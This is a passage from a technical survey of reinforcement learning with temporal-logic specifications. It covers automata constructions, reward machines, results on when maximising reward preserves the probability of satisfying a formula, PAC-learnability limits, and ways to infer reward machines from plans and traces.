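A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express F G dock by guessing when the final stay at the dock begins. It accepts a run if some guess is right, which is fine for checking a complete run. An agent has to make the guesses during the run, without knowing the random outcomes still to come.

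An extreme example is an automaton that guesses the result of each coin toss in advance and gets stuck if it is wrong. For every sequence of tosses, some series of guesses is right, so the automaton accepts every sequence and the true satisfaction probability is 1. But in the product with a fair coin, an agent that has to make these guesses gets through n tosses with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its chance of never getting stuck is 0.

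A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton restricts nondeterministic choices. It has an initial part and a deterministic final part, which contains all the accepting transitions. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) uses a version whose initial part is also deterministic, so the only choice is when to jump to the final part and where to land. The automaton cannot return to the initial part after the jump.

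The jump uses no input, and in the product MDP it becomes an extra action that changes the automaton state but not the environment. For F G dock, the initial part is a single waiting state. After the jump, each further step at the dock is an accepting transition, and leaving the dock leads to a state from which the automaton can't accept. The agent can wait until it is safely docked before it jumps, so it doesn't have to predict anything. Waiting doesn't reduce its chance of satisfying the formula, since F G dock doesn't restrict what happens before the final stay.

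These automata can express every LTL formula. According to Hasanbeig and colleagues, the translation is singly exponential when no "until" occurs inside an "always"; otherwise, the resulting automaton is nearly the same size as a deterministic Rabin automaton. They also warn that some constructions produce automata unsuitable for computing satisfaction probabilities, so the choice of tool matters.

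### Visiting A and B for ever

The patrol formula G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c requires an agent to visit A and B infinitely often and never enter C. Its automaton has two states, one for runs that have not entered C and one for runs that have. It is deterministic, so the agent never has to guess which transition to take. It has two accepting sets, one containing the transitions with *a* and the other those with *b*.

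If every accepting transition earned a reward, the agent could collect rewards endlessly at A and ignore B. Hasanbeig and colleagues prevent this with an "accepting frontier", a list of the accepting sets that the agent still has to visit. The agent gets a reward only for visiting a set on the list, and the algorithm then removes that set. After removing the last set, the algorithm resets the list.

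In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020) found that this can fail because the agent doesn't see the list. In their example, A and B are rooms off the same corridor. Whenever the agent is in the corridor, the automaton is in the same state, whichever room the agent visited last. A policy that takes one fixed action in each product state therefore always chooses the same room. The list can differ here even when the automaton's state is the same, although Hasanbeig and colleagues had argued that the list depends only on that state. A policy that chose between the rooms at random would satisfy the formula, but Q-learning normally produces a policy that takes the highest-valued action.

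The solution is to store the list in the automaton. Oura and colleagues add a memory vector with one entry for each accepting set. An entry changes from 0 to 1 when the agent visits the set, and all entries return to 0 once every set has had a visit. An accepting transition earns a reward only if the entry for its set was 0. With a reward of 1, a patrol might go like this:

| Step | Propositions | Reward | Memory afterwards (A, B) |
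|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a} | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | {} | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | {a} | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 4 | {b} | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 5 | {b} | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 6 | {a} | 1 | (0, 0) |

The second visit to A earns no reward because the agent still has to visit B. The memory now records which of the two the agent must visit next, so a deterministic policy can choose different actions in the corridor and alternate between A and B.

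Oura and colleagues tested this in an environment with eight rooms, four of them forbidden, where moves failed a tenth of the time. Over 100 training sessions, the agent learned to patrol correctly. It learned faster than an agent whose automaton had a single accepting set, because that automaton fixes the order of the visits and gives fewer rewards. For n places, the memory makes the automaton about (2ⁿ − 1)/n times as large as the single-set version, or 1.5 times as large for two places and 102 times for ten.

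Their theorem shows only that, with γ close enough to 1, an optimal policy satisfies the formula with a probability above zero whenever some policy can. They leave maximising that probability to future work.

### Reaching a sink

Hahn and colleagues replace the requirement to take accepting transitions infinitely often with a single event, reaching a sink state that they add to the product MDP. They choose a number ζ (zeta) slightly below 1, and each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The agent gets a reward only when it reaches the sink, where it then stays.

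A run with infinitely many accepting transitions has infinitely many chances to enter the sink, so it enters with probability 1. A run with only k accepting transitions enters with probability 1 − ζᵏ. If an agent makes ten accepting transitions and then can make no more, it has a 9.6 per cent chance of being rewarded despite violating the formula when ζ = 0.99, and a 1 per cent chance when ζ = 0.999. When ζ is close enough to 1, the policy most likely to reach the sink is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

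The right ζ depends on the environment, which the learner does not know. One test problem has two routes. The first has accepting transitions along the way but ends in a trap, while the second has none until it reaches a region where the agent can take them forever. With low ζ, Q-learning assigned both routes the same value after 20,000 episodes. The resulting policy chose between them at random and satisfied the formula half the time. Q-learning's estimate for the first route fell to the correct value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

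### More efficient successors

According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, earlier methods with optimality guarantees are impractical because they need too much experience and nobody knows how to set their main parameters. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) address both problems in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*. Their method counts the accepting states that the agent has visited in a run and raises the reward as the count grows, so early visits, which may lead to a trap, earn little reward. It also copies each experience to every automaton state, as CRM does for reward machines.

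They also give formulas for the reward cap and γ. Let C be the expected number of accepting visits before a run gets trapped, D the expected number of non-accepting states before a run settles into success, and N the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. Capping the reward at 1/C and setting γ to 1 − 1/(CN + D) is then enough. In one of their grids, C and D are at most 10 and N is 1, which gives a cap of 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

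Without such knowledge, C and D can be as large as the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability, and N as large as the number of states. For 100 states and a smallest probability of 0.1, the cap falls to 0.001 and γ rises to about 0.99999, which would make learning extremely slow. Shao and Kwiatkowska used a cap of 0.1 and a γ of 0.99 in all their main experiments. When they raised the cap to 0.5 or lowered γ to 0.9 on the grid, the agent failed to learn the optimal policy.

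They evaluated each learned policy with PRISM, which computes exact satisfaction probabilities from a model of the environment. On an 8 × 8 frozen lake, where the agent had to keep returning to one of two camps without falling into a hole, the versions with copied experiences found the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps. The methods of Hahn and colleagues, Hasanbeig and colleagues and a third group had barely begun to improve after 1.2 million steps. In an icy version of the office world, copying experiences made each step take longer but cut the time to an optimal policy from 97 to 28 seconds. All these environments were small enough to store the learned values in a table.

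### Restraining bolts

The methods so far derive the agent's whole reward from the formula. De Giacomo and colleagues instead consider an agent that already has a reward, and add a specification from outside. They call the addition a restraining bolt, after the device attached to droids in *Star Wars* to limit what they do.

In one example of a restraining bolt, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot senses where the items and the people are, and gets a reward for each delivery. The host wants everyone to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. Checking these rules requires each guest's identity, age and items received, none of which the robot can sense. The bolt has its own sensors for these facts and a list of LTLf or LDLf formulas, each with a reward.

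After each step, the bolt updates the automaton for each formula, adds any reward earned under the formulas to the robot's own reward, and sends the robot the current automaton states. As in a product MDP, the robot then learns from its own observations and the automaton states, using an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning. Nobody has to specify how the robot's observations relate to the bolt's, because the robot learns from experience which of its actions earn the extra reward.

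The robot can learn not to take beer to a table if the same child sits there in every run. But if the guests change places, its sensors and the automaton states may not reveal who is a minor before it serves the drink.

A restraining bolt also influences the agent only through rewards, whereas a shield blocks unsafe actions outright. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves, and the bolt adds a reward of 5 at the end of a party if no minor got alcohol. Without discounting, the robot does better by breaking the rule if that lets it serve six more drinks. The bolt's rewards must outweigh such gains, so its designer must know at least the order of magnitude of the robot's own rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues leave open how to choose the right scale.

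## When maximising the reward does not maximise satisfaction

For several of the methods in the previous section, the policy that earns the most reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula, but only if γ or ζ is close enough to 1. How close depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. Since 2021, researchers have worked out how much of this restriction is unavoidable.

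### Two routes to one goal

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls a translation from specifications to rewards optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. The translation can use the environment's states, actions, initial state and labelling function, but not its transition probabilities, so the same reward has to work whatever those probabilities are. A policy that maximises the probability of satisfaction need not be optimal for the reward, so the reward may favour the faster of two equally reliable policies, as long as it never makes a less reliable one optimal.

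Discounting can violate this requirement. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal (F goal) and can choose between two routes. The safe route always gets there, in 20 steps. The risky route gets there in 5 steps half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. If the agent gets a reward of 1 on the step after it arrives, the routes have these values:

| Discount factor | Safe route | Risky route | Better for the reward |
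|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 | 0.5 × 0.9⁵ = 0.30 | risky |
| 0.99 | 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.99⁵ = 0.48 | safe |

With γ = 0.9, an agent that learns perfectly takes the risky route and fails in half of its runs. The safe route has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.955. This threshold depends on the map. It rises to 0.9965 if the safe route takes 200 steps, and to 0.9993 if the safe route takes 20 steps but the risky route succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

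The example depends on randomness. If each action had only one possible outcome, a run would either succeed and receive a positive reward or fail and receive none, so the policy that maximised reward would succeed whenever success was possible.

### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

A cleverer reward machine can't solve the problem. Alur and colleagues prove that no optimality-preserving translation to discounted reward machines exists even for a formula as simple as F goal. The result has three premises:

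- The translation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.
- The environment stays as it is, and only the reward changes.
- The return is a discounted sum with a fixed γ below 1.

The proof uses an environment in which the agent can try a gate or enter a waiting room. The gate leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. In the waiting room, each step leads to the goal with probability q.

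1. If p = 1 and q = 0, only the gate succeeds, so the machine must give the gate a higher return than the waiting room, by some definite gap.
2. Now raise q to a tiny positive number. An agent in the waiting room is certain to reach the goal eventually, but it will very probably still be waiting during the early steps, which make up nearly all of the discounted return. Its return therefore hardly changes.
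3. Lower p to just below 1. The gate's return falls slightly but stays above the waiting room's. The optimal policy for the reward still tries the gate, although the waiting room now has the higher satisfaction probability.

With a reward of 1 on arrival, γ = 0.99, p = 0.99 and q = 0.0001, the gate has a value of 0.99 and the waiting room has a value of about 0.01.

The proof does not depend on the machine's memory being finite, so it also rules out discounted rewards that depend on the whole history. A small modification extends it to safety conditions. The problem arises in translating the formula into a reward machine, not in constructing the product MDP, which gives every policy the same return as the machine does.

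### Small errors in the reward, large errors in satisfaction

Alur and colleagues then drop the second premise and allow changes to the environment, as long as the learner can simulate the new environment from the old one without knowing the transition probabilities. They call such a change a sampling-based reduction. Adding a sink state, as Hahn and colleagues do, is one example.

A learner with limited experience usually finds a policy that is only nearly optimal for the reward. A reduction should therefore also be robust, meaning that for any tolerance in satisfaction probability, every policy whose reward is close enough to optimal has a satisfaction probability within that tolerance of the optimum. Alur and colleagues prove that no robust reduction turns safety or reachability conditions into discounted rewards if each step in the new environment uses at most one step in the original.

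Discounted rewards are robust to small modelling errors. If two environments have almost the same transition probabilities, an optimal policy for one is nearly optimal for the other. Safety conditions lack this property. Suppose a robot on a ledge must never fall, and it can stand still or jump. In one version of the environment, standing is always safe and jumping always ends in a fall. In the other, the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping on each step that it stands, and a jump has the same chance of landing safely. A robot that stands forever in the second version is certain to fall eventually, so the best policy there is to jump at once, which has a one-in-a-million chance of success but always fails in the first version.

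The reduction doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it changes both versions in the same way, and the two new environments are also almost identical. An optimal policy for the discounted reward in one is therefore nearly optimal in the other. If the reduction were robust, that policy would correspond to one that is optimal for the safety condition in the second version and nearly optimal in the first, but no such policy exists.

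Many designers would prefer the policy that maximises the discounted reward here. With a reward of 1 for each safe step and γ = 0.99, standing in the second version has a value of about 99.99 out of a possible 100, while jumping has a value of almost zero. A robot that stands for a million steps on average before it slips is more useful than one that almost certainly falls at once. Both count as failures under the formula "never fall" because it applies to an infinite run.

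### Learning from a finite number of steps

The translation to rewards is only part of the obstacle. A standard guarantee for learning algorithms is that they are probably approximately correct (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ, and the learned policy must be within ε of the best possible value with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps needed may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

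Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "At the dock now and at the next step" is finitary, but F goal, G ¬decoration and G F dock are not. At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved the narrower result that no PAC algorithm works for all safety conditions.

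Yang and colleagues' proof compares two environments. In both, the agent starts in a room with two buttons, and each press takes effect with probability p. In environment 1, when a press takes effect, the left button takes the agent to the goal and the right button takes it to a dead end. In environment 2, the buttons are swapped. The task is F goal, and an agent that keeps pressing the correct button succeeds with probability 1.

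1. No policy does well in both environments. Every run eventually leaves the room, and the press that ends the stay leads to the goal in one environment and to the dead end in the other. A policy's two satisfaction probabilities therefore add up to 1, so it can't be within ε of optimal in both for any ε below one half.
2. Until a press has an effect, the agent's experience is the same in both environments. In at least one of them, its chance of settling on a good policy is then no better than one half.
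3. The chance that any of N presses has an effect is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 10⁻⁸ and a million presses, this is about 1 per cent.

So after a million presses, the agent has at most about a 50.5 per cent chance of having learned a good policy in one of the two environments. For a failure rate of δ, it needs at least ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p) steps. With δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 steps for p = 0.001 and 161 million for p = 10⁻⁸. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of steps is enough for every environment.

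The same construction works for every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has an infinite trace where, at every point, some continuation would reverse the verdict. For G ¬decoration, this is the trace without decorations, since a decoration can always come later. Yang and colleagues label the states so that one exit from the room preserves the verdict and the other reverses it, which makes choosing the right button as hard as before.

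They also ran 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm, including the sink method, on the two-button problem and a grid world. The number of steps needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. A dependence on p was to be expected in these environments, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but don't show how often the difficulty arises elsewhere.

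In the two-button example, the choice of button hardly matters over a million steps, because even the best policy reaches the goal in at most about 1 per cent of runs of that length. The guarantee fails because the formula gives full credit for a success after hundreds of millions of steps. Rare accidents are harder to dismiss, because training can miss them and they can still occur in use. If an action causes a breakdown once in 10⁸ steps, a million steps of training will probably not reveal it, but there would be about ten breakdowns on average in a fleet of 1,000 robots that each take the action a million times.

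Both theorems concern worst-case environments. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms work well in practice and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. Shao and Kwiatkowska's frozen-lake results fit this view.

### Shorter horizons and prior knowledge

The most direct solution is to put a time limit in the specification, such as "reach the goal within 100 steps", which makes the formula finitary. The learner can then use an automaton that also tracks time. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and no discounting, the expected return equals the satisfaction probability.

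The drawback is that the limit becomes part of the task. With a limit of 10 steps, the safe route in the earlier example counts as a certain failure, and the agent again takes the risky one. A long enough limit avoids this mistake but makes learning slower. Yang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of steps contains a term proportional to H⁴, where H is the limit, so a limit ten times longer can multiply the bound by 10,000. The formula also becomes long, because plain LTL has no short way to write "for 100 steps".

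Another reply is to assume some knowledge of the environment. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and others that has a PAC guarantee if the designer supplies a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. In the two-button example, if the agent knows that p is at least 0.001, about 1,600 presses are enough for a failure rate of 10 per cent. But the bound has to hold for every transition, including those nobody has seen, and data from the environment can't establish it, because a million uneventful steps are compatible with a probability of 10⁻⁸. Assuming such a bound is plausible for a simulator whose code the designer can read, but much less so for a real street.

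An algorithm can also report the smallest tolerance it could guarantee in the time available. Ashok and colleagues took this approach in 2019 for reachability conditions. It avoids overstating the guarantee, but the reported tolerance can be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### Changing how the objective treats time

Other approaches keep the infinite run but change the discounting. Alur and colleagues describe a method, published by Bozkurt and colleagues in 2020, that uses two discount factors, γ₁ < γ₂ < 1. In accepting states of the product MDP, the agent gets a reward of 1 − γ₁ and the discount factor is γ₁. In all other states, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ₂. An agent that reaches accepting states and stays in them collects a discounted total of 1, counted from its arrival. The steps before arrival discount this total only slightly if γ₂ is close to 1.

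Suppose the agent in the two-route example can stay at the goal, in an accepting state, after it arrives. With γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.999, the safe route has a value of 0.999²⁰ = 0.98 and the risky route 0.5 × 0.999⁵ = 0.50, close to their satisfaction probabilities of 1 and 0.5. If the safe route takes 2,000 steps, however, its value drops to 0.14 and the risky route again has the higher value. The method preserves optimality only if the discount factors are high enough, and the threshold again depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

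Littman and colleagues changed the meaning of the formula instead. In their geometric LTL, each temporal operator applies within a time window of random length, which can expire at any step with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1, the window stays open for the 20 steps of the safe route with probability 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, and the risky route succeeds in time with probability 0.30. A discount factor of 0.9 gives the same values. The agent still chooses the risky route, but that choice is now correct by definition. Safety conditions also become weaker. If the window for "always avoid decorations" expires with probability 0.001 per step, it has less than one chance in 20,000 of still being open after 10,000 steps, so a breakage that late almost never counts.

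Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, treat an objective as a function that scores every infinite run. They show that if this function is uniformly continuous, the objective is PAC-learnable in the amount of experience required. Uniform continuity means that for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H after which the rest of the run can change the score by at most ε. If a program can also compute the score to any desired precision, the objective is PAC-learnable in the amount of computation too.

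A discounted reward machine with rewards between 0 and 1 meets the condition, because the rewards after step H add at most γᴴ / (1 − γ). For a tolerance of 0.01, H is 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and 917 steps at γ = 0.99. The formula F goal doesn't meet it, because reaching the goal changes the score from 0 to 1 however late it happens. Yang and colleagues use their theorem to prove that simple reward machines, the objective with two discount factors and geometric LTL are all PAC-learnable.

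This guarantee doesn't require the number of steps to grow only polynomially, so learning can still be very slow. It also applies only to the objective as the designer has written it, with fixed discount factors or expiry probabilities, and not to the LTL formula behind it. These objectives are learnable because distant events hardly affect their value, but for the same reason they can rank a slow but certain success below a fast but uncertain one.

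### Average reward instead of discounted reward

The limit-average reward is the average reward per step over an endless run, so early rewards have no advantage over later ones. If a reward machine gives a reward of 1 on every step after the agent has reached the goal, the safe route has an average of 1 and the risky route an average of 0.5, regardless of their lengths. Alur and colleagues use such machines in optimality-preserving translations of reachability and safety conditions.

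They also show that this approach fails for G F dock if the machine reads only propositions. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step at the dock. One policy always docks once every 1,000 steps, so its average reward is 0.001. Another stays at the dock permanently in 99 per cent of runs and breaks down immediately in the rest, so its average is 0.99. The second policy earns more reward, although the first is more likely to satisfy the formula. A machine with more memory could keep giving rewards for a while after each visit, but its memory is finite, and in some environments the gaps between visits will be too long for it to cover.

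Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) overcome this in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* with a reward machine that reads the environment's states and actions as well as the propositions. Their translation covers all ω-regular objectives, which are the conditions on infinite runs that finite automata can express. These include every LTL formula.

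The construction starts from the product of the environment and a deterministic Rabin automaton. In this product, an accepting end component is a group of states and actions that lets the agent stay in the group for ever, move between all its states and meet the acceptance condition. A run that satisfies the formula ends up in such a group with probability 1. However, a reward of 1 for every step in the group could also go to runs that violate the formula. For example, if a robot can move freely between a corridor and its dock, the two places form an accepting group for G F dock, and a robot that waited in the corridor for ever would collect the full reward. The machine therefore selects one action for each state so that the robot keeps returning to the dock, and stops giving reward if the robot takes any other action.

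Finding these groups requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. When the learner lacks this knowledge, the machine records every transition that occurs and computes the groups from that record. Each time a new transition is recorded, an agent that has deviated gets another chance to earn rewards.

Le and colleagues prove that no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that the best average reward equals the best satisfaction probability. A policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best therefore has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the best. This doesn't contradict the theorem about robust reductions, because that theorem concerns targets that, like discounted rewards but unlike average rewards, tolerate small modelling errors.

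One drawback is that the machine can be very large. It may need a separate state for every set of transitions that the agent could have seen, so 30 conceivable transitions could require over a billion states. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine only needs to be about as large as the automaton.

The other drawback is that learning succeeds only in the limit. Le and colleagues' algorithm works in rounds. In round k, it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure rate of 1/k². These failure rates add up to less than 2, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every policy it produces is therefore optimal, but nobody can tell when that round has come. In the two-route example, the discount factor is high enough from round 23 if the safe route takes 20 steps, but only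 from round 282 if it takes 200.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use average rewards for agents that learn in a single run that never restarts. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and later relax this assumption slightly. A simple product with an automaton can destroy this property, because the automaton may enter a state that it never leaves. They therefore construct reward machines that preserve the property. In their experiments, the method reliably converged to optimal policies, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

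Their method covers only absolute liveness specifications, whose verdict doesn't change if any finite sequence of events comes first. These include G F dock but not G ¬decoration. Kazemi and colleagues point out that putting "eventually" in front of any satisfiable formula produces an absolute liveness specification. Doing this to a safety condition removes most of its protection, because "eventually, always avoid decorations" allows the agent to break any finite number of them first.

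### Which open problems these results settle

Alur and colleagues ended with four open problems, and the translation to average rewards bears on three of them:

| Open problem | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Is there an optimality-preserving translation from LTL to limit-average reward machines? | Yes, as Le and colleagues prove |
| 2. Is there an optimality-preserving reduction from LTL to rewards that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities? | Yes for average rewards, as a consequence of the first answer |
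| 3. Is there a robust reduction to discounted rewards if one step of the new environment can take any number of steps in the original? | Not settled by these results |
| 4. Is there an algorithm that learns optimal policies for every LTL formula in the limit? | Yes, as Le and colleagues prove |

Le and colleagues claim only the first and fourth answers. The second follows because Alur and colleagues define reductions broadly enough to include translations that leave the environment unchanged. The second answer does not cover discounted rewards, for which a non-robust reduction that preserves optimality might still exist. Even a positive answer to the third problem might have little practical use, since Alur and colleagues note that there might be no bound on how long a single step of the new environment takes to simulate.

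## Obtaining a machine from plans, demonstrations and experience

A program can produce a reward machine from a description of what actions do, the rewards of past runs or an expert's behaviour. How much to trust the result depends on which other machines the evidence rules out.

### Machines from plans

A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Its input, the planning domain, lists high-level actions and the facts each one requires and changes. In CraftWorld, a Minecraft-like grid, the action "use factory" requires wood and iron, uses them up and produces a bridge. One plan for a bridge is to get wood, get iron and use the factory. Each of these actions takes many moves on the grid, but the labelling function can detect its result. The plan therefore translates directly into a reward machine that changes state after each completed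 action.

This machine enforces an order that the factory doesn't require. If the agent picks up iron first, the machine stays in its initial state, which it leaves only when the agent gets wood, so the agent has to return for the iron later. A partial-order plan avoids this by requiring only that the agent get both wood and iron before using the factory. Illanes and colleagues built machines from single plans of both types and got better results with partial-order plans.

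*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) builds a machine from every partial-order plan for the goal. In CraftWorld, the agent can also make a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed, so the machine accepts either bridge, with the materials collected in either order. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with iron (3 cells away), wood (6) and the factory (8) to the east, and grass (2), more wood (4) and the toolshed (5) to the west.

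| Plans behind the machine | Shortest successful route | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wood, then iron, then factory | east to the wood, back to the iron, east to the factory | 14 |
| Wood and iron in any order, then factory | iron, wood, factory | 8 |
| All plans for a bridge | grass, wood, toolshed | 5 |

The machine gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent finishes, so without discounting, the best policy is the fastest one the machine allows. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the maximally permissive machine is at least as good as one for any single-plan machine. That policy is also the fastest overall if the planning domain is adequate, meaning that the fastest solution goes through the steps of some plan in a permitted order. In the corridor, a domain that leaves out grass is not adequate.

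Even the maximally permissive machine can impose a needless restriction. Each of its states records a sequence of steps that begins some plan, and neither bridge plan contains unneeded steps. If the agent picks up grass and then iron, the machine ignores the iron and accepts only the rope bridge from then on, although the agent could still make a bridge at the factory.

The experiments covered three tasks, each on ten maps of 41 × 41 cells, with 10 million training steps per agent. In all three tasks, agents with the maximally permissive machine earned more reward than the typical agent with a single-plan machine, but they converged more slowly. On one map, where either gold or a gem counted as success, the permissive machine and a machine for the gem plan alone both led the agent to the gem in 60 steps. A machine for the rope-bridge plan led to gold in 63 steps, and the agent with the iron-bridge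 plan still couldn't complete the task after training. A single-plan machine can therefore do as well as the permissive one if the designer picks the right plan, but the right plan can depend on where the agent starts. The maps were chosen so that it did, which favours the permissive machine. In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of planning actions.

A machine built this way covers only the achievement condition. It ignores events that aren't in any plan, so breaking a decoration on the way to the factory doesn't change its state. The designer has to add the safety condition separately.

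When several agents act at once, the result of a plan may depend on what the others do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express what a group of agents can guarantee regardless of what the other agents do. A model checker, a program that tests formulas against a model of the environment, can determine whether the group has a strategy for achieving its goal. Varricchione and colleagues cite ATL model checking as another way to generate reward machines, from a strategy instead of a plan.

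### The smallest machine that fits the rewards

Without a planning domain, the agent can infer a machine from traces and their rewards. Many machines fit any finite set of traces. One with a separate state for every prefix of every trace reproduces the data but predicts nothing about new runs. Most methods therefore look for the machine with the fewest states that reproduces all the observed rewards. A SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy logical constraints, can find it by looking for a machine with one state, then two, and so on.

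*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) lists several methods that learn a machine from experience in fully observable environments. One is the joint inference method of Xu and colleagues (2020), in which the agent learns a policy using its current machine. Whenever the rewards from a run contradict that machine, the agent adds the run's trace to its data and fits a new machine.

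The coffee errand without decorations shows how such a loop can proceed. The agent starts with a one-state machine that always predicts a reward of 0:

| Trace | Observed rewards | Predicted rewards | New machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| {coffee}, {}, {office} | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | one state, where *office* gives 1 |
| {office} | 0 | 1 | two states: {} leads to the second, where *office* gives 1 |
| {}, {office} | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | two states: {coffee} leads to the second, where *office* gives 1 |

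After the second trace, the data don't show whether the coffee or the uneventful step made the difference. Both explanations need two states, and in this example the solver picks the wrong explanation. The agent acts on it, doesn't get the reward it expects, and then fits the correct machine.

A new machine can make the old policy useless. Xu and colleagues transfer some of the learned Q-values to the new machine, though Varricchione and colleagues note that this isn't always possible. They also object that such methods need successful runs to learn from. The loop in the example begins only when the agent delivers coffee by chance, which may take a very long time in a large environment with rare rewards.

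Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2020) infer subgoal automata with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. They also use reward shaping to encourage exploration.

A learner can also choose informative traces instead of waiting for them. Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, uses queries about what output a particular trace produces and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the answer must include a counterexample. In the errand, the algorithm could query the trace {}, {office} as soon as two explanations remain. It can be difficult to find someone or something to answer these queries. In the adaptations that Toro Icarte and colleagues list, the answers come from a known model of the MDP, from expert demonstrations or from the agent's own experience. An agent without a model has to produce the trace by acting, which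 can take many attempts if its actions have random outcomes. It also can't confirm that a machine is correct, since failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

### Machines as memory under partial observability

If the agent sees only part of its environment, it may need to remember facts that don't affect the reward directly. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' cookie domain, a hallway connects three rooms. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. It sees only what is in its current room.

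A one-state machine that outputs 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise predicts every reward correctly, and it is the smallest machine possible. But it provides no memory, so an agent in the hallway can't tell whether it has pressed the button or which room it has already searched.

Choosing the machine whose optimal policy earns the most reward would solve this, but the learner would have to compute an optimal policy for every candidate. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead look for a machine that makes the next observation predictable. They call a machine perfect if, after every possible history,

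Pr(o′, r | history, a) = Pr(o′, r | o, u, a)

Here o is the current observation, u the machine state, a the action, o′ the next observation and r the reward. The machine state then contains everything useful about the past, so an optimal policy based on o and u is also optimal for the original problem. A perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many different beliefs about the environment's hidden state and the propositions are detailed enough.

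Estimating these probabilities takes a lot of computation, especially when observations are images, so the search uses a simpler criterion based on which sets of propositions can follow each other. For each machine state u and current set σ, let N(u, σ) contain every set that came next in the training traces. The search minimizes the sum of log |N(u, σ)| over all steps, where |N(u, σ)| is the number of sets in N(u, σ). Before the search, the researchers can remove immediate repetitions from the traces, so that eight steps in the hallway count as one.

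With the one-state machine, five different sets can follow the hallway: the orange room, and the blue and green rooms each with or without a cookie. Each such step costs log 5, or about 1.61. A perfect machine for the cookie domain has four states and a lower cost:

| What the machine state records | What can follow the hallway | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| There is no cookie | orange, empty blue, empty green | log 3 = 1.10 |
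| The cookie is in the green or the blue room | orange, blue with or without it, green with or without it | log 5 = 1.61 |
| The cookie is in the green room | orange, empty blue, green with the cookie | log 3 = 1.10 |
| The cookie is in the blue room | orange, blue with the cookie, empty green | log 3 = 1.10 |

Local search looks for a machine with a low objective value. It starts with a random machine, evaluates every machine that differs from it in one transition, and moves to the best of them. When no change helps, it restarts from another random machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared this with two exact methods and with tabu search, a local search that avoids recently visited solutions. Within a ten-minute limit, the exact methods did well on small training sets, but local search with restarts usually found the best machines for large ones. With 62 parallel workers, local search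 with restarts took less than 2.5 minutes on a million steps of experience.

The full algorithm collects 200,000 random steps, fits a machine with at most ten states and starts learning a policy. If the agent then observes a set of propositions that isn't in N(u, σ), it adds the current trace to its data and searches for a new machine. It adopts the new machine only if that machine has a lower objective value than the current one, in which case it relearns the policy from scratch.

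Copying experiences between machine states, as QRM does, is riskier in a partially observable environment than in a fully observable one. For example, an agent can't find a cookie in the green room if the machine state indicates that the cookie is in the blue room. The method therefore copies an experience to another machine state only if the training traces show that the observed propositions can occur there.

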